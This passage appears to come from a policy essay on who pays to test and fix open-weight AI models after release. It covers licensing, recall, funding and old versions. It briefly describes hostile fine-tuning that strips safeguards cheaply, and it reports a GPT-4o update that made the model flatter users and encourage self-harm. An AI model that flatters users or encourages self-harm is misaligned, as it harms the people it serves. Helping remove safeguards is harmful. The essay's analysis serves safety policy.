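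Checking whether a correction has worked is also difficult. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000, a test with 500 conversations has a 61% chance of missing it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* also found that safety scores can shift after trivial changes to the test's set-up. *SafeTune* (2026) presents a free library for finding and repairing safety losses after fine-tuning, but leaves open whether the repairs survive further fine-tuning and whether its advice works on models from other developers whose training history is unknown.

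People can remove a model's safeguards on purpose, too. In independent tests, according to Casper and colleagues, even the best defences have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Even if a defence could withstand thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break it. Maintenance funding can't do much to stop users who remove safeguards deliberately. Work before release may help more. In one study that Casper and colleagues cite, filtering dangerous material out of the training data used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. But the filter also removed many harmless documents, and developers who notice a filtering mistake only after training may have to start again.

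Developers also can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. When OpenAI found in 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, it restored an earlier version. It couldn't have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. All downloaded software has this problem, and Log4j's maintainers couldn't recall old copies either. But they could offer a fix that any user could install without losing much, which is harder to do for a model.

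### Why companies pay for releases

Mistral sells access to Large 4, which it presents as a foundation for "sovereign AI", meaning that organisations own and control the AI they use. The model's licence lets most firms use the weights for free, but a company that sells hosted access to models needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers an earlier model, excludes companies with monthly revenue above $20 million.

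The Open Source Definition would not allow either restriction, but both reduce free riding because they let Mistral charge some of the firms that gain most from its work. Selling licences to hosting companies also gives Mistral a list of them, so it can warn them about a fault. Daniel Stenberg has no such list for curl. But Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive as developers adapt a model, sometimes against the original licence's terms. So some firms may use a derived model without paying, whether or not they know the original licence still applies.

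Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, explaining that customers wanted control over their AI, including the freedom to run it on their own hardware (Amazon, 2026). *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon also sells Ergo through its cloud service and is testing a faster version on its own chips. Free weights can attract customers to the cloud service and the chips. The device makers in Maurer and Scotchmer's survey had a similar reason to share code.

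This makes Amazon a good candidate for the large user in Olson's "privileged" group. If a fault in Ergo drives away cloud customers, Amazon may gain enough from fixing it to pay the whole cost, and everyone else can download the new version. Amazon has much less reason to fix a fault that appears only in somebody else's fine-tuned copy.

Non-profit developers such as Ai2 rely on grants, and a funder may prefer to fund a new model over another year of corrections to an old one. Ai2 publishes training data and code along with its models' weights, which makes it easier for outsiders to trace a fault to its source, but retraining still takes a lot of computing power.

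### Who pays for testing and corrections

Several kinds of organisation pay for outside tests. Han and Takahashi work at a Japanese public research institute. UK AISI studies safeguards for open-weight models, and some of its staff helped write the paper by Casper and colleagues. Casper and colleagues note that users can easily disable some of the safeguards, but that those still help against accidental harm and that other developers can build them into products.

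Security companies have a commercial reason to test models. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models for the technology company Cisco and found weaknesses in all of them. Cisco sells protection against such weaknesses, so it has a reason to keep looking for them, but also to emphasise them.

Developers arrange some tests themselves. Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with software developers, security specialists and government authorities before releasing Large 4's weights. But Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against malicious fine-tuning before release. They also note that there is no agreed standard procedure for such tests.

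These organisations pay to find faults, but most have no duty to correct them. PHP's funders faced the same problem after the 2024 audit. The problem is worse for derived models, because the original developer may not know they exist and the person who fine-tuned one may have stopped maintaining it.

Developers' promises to fix models after release can be fairly loose. According to KIberblick, Mistral noticed after the preview that Large 4 could make it easier to attack other people's computers, and it plans to tighten the safeguards over the coming months. People who run their own copies will benefit only if they install the new versions. Large 4 has a modified MIT licence, and the standard MIT text provides software "as is" and gives users no right to repairs. NVIDIA tells anyone who builds Mistral Small 4 into a product to test it further for their own use.

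A firmer promise would state how long the developer will keep fixing each version and where users should report problems. PHP's users can look up when their version loses support, which at least gives them a date to plan around.

### What happens to old versions

The optimistic case is that companies will maintain their open-weight models because they want people to adopt them. Large 4's extra training before release and Mistral's plan for stronger safeguards fit this view. Amazon's sales of Ergo through its cloud service also fit, since paying customers are likely to complain when something goes wrong.

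Developers have less incentive to fix an old model once a better one is out, because they gain more from persuading users to switch. But users may have good reasons to stay. The new version might need more expensive hardware, and a hospital that has fine-tuned and tested the old one would have to repeat that work. Users of ordinary software postpone installing fixes for similar reasons.

A model's age seems to affect its safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models that might control robots caring for patients. The median rate of safety violations was 72.8% for open-weight models and 23.7% for closed ones. But an old version of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 violated the rules 93.3% of the time, which the researchers attribute partly to its age. The open and closed models may also differ in size and age, so the gap between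 them doesn't measure neglect after release.

Both views may therefore be right about different models. A company will probably keep correcting its newest model for as long as it brings in customers, while old versions and other people's fine-tuned copies are more likely to go uncorrected. Judging how serious this is would require knowing which versions people still run. Download counts don't measure current use, because someone can download a model once and use it for years.
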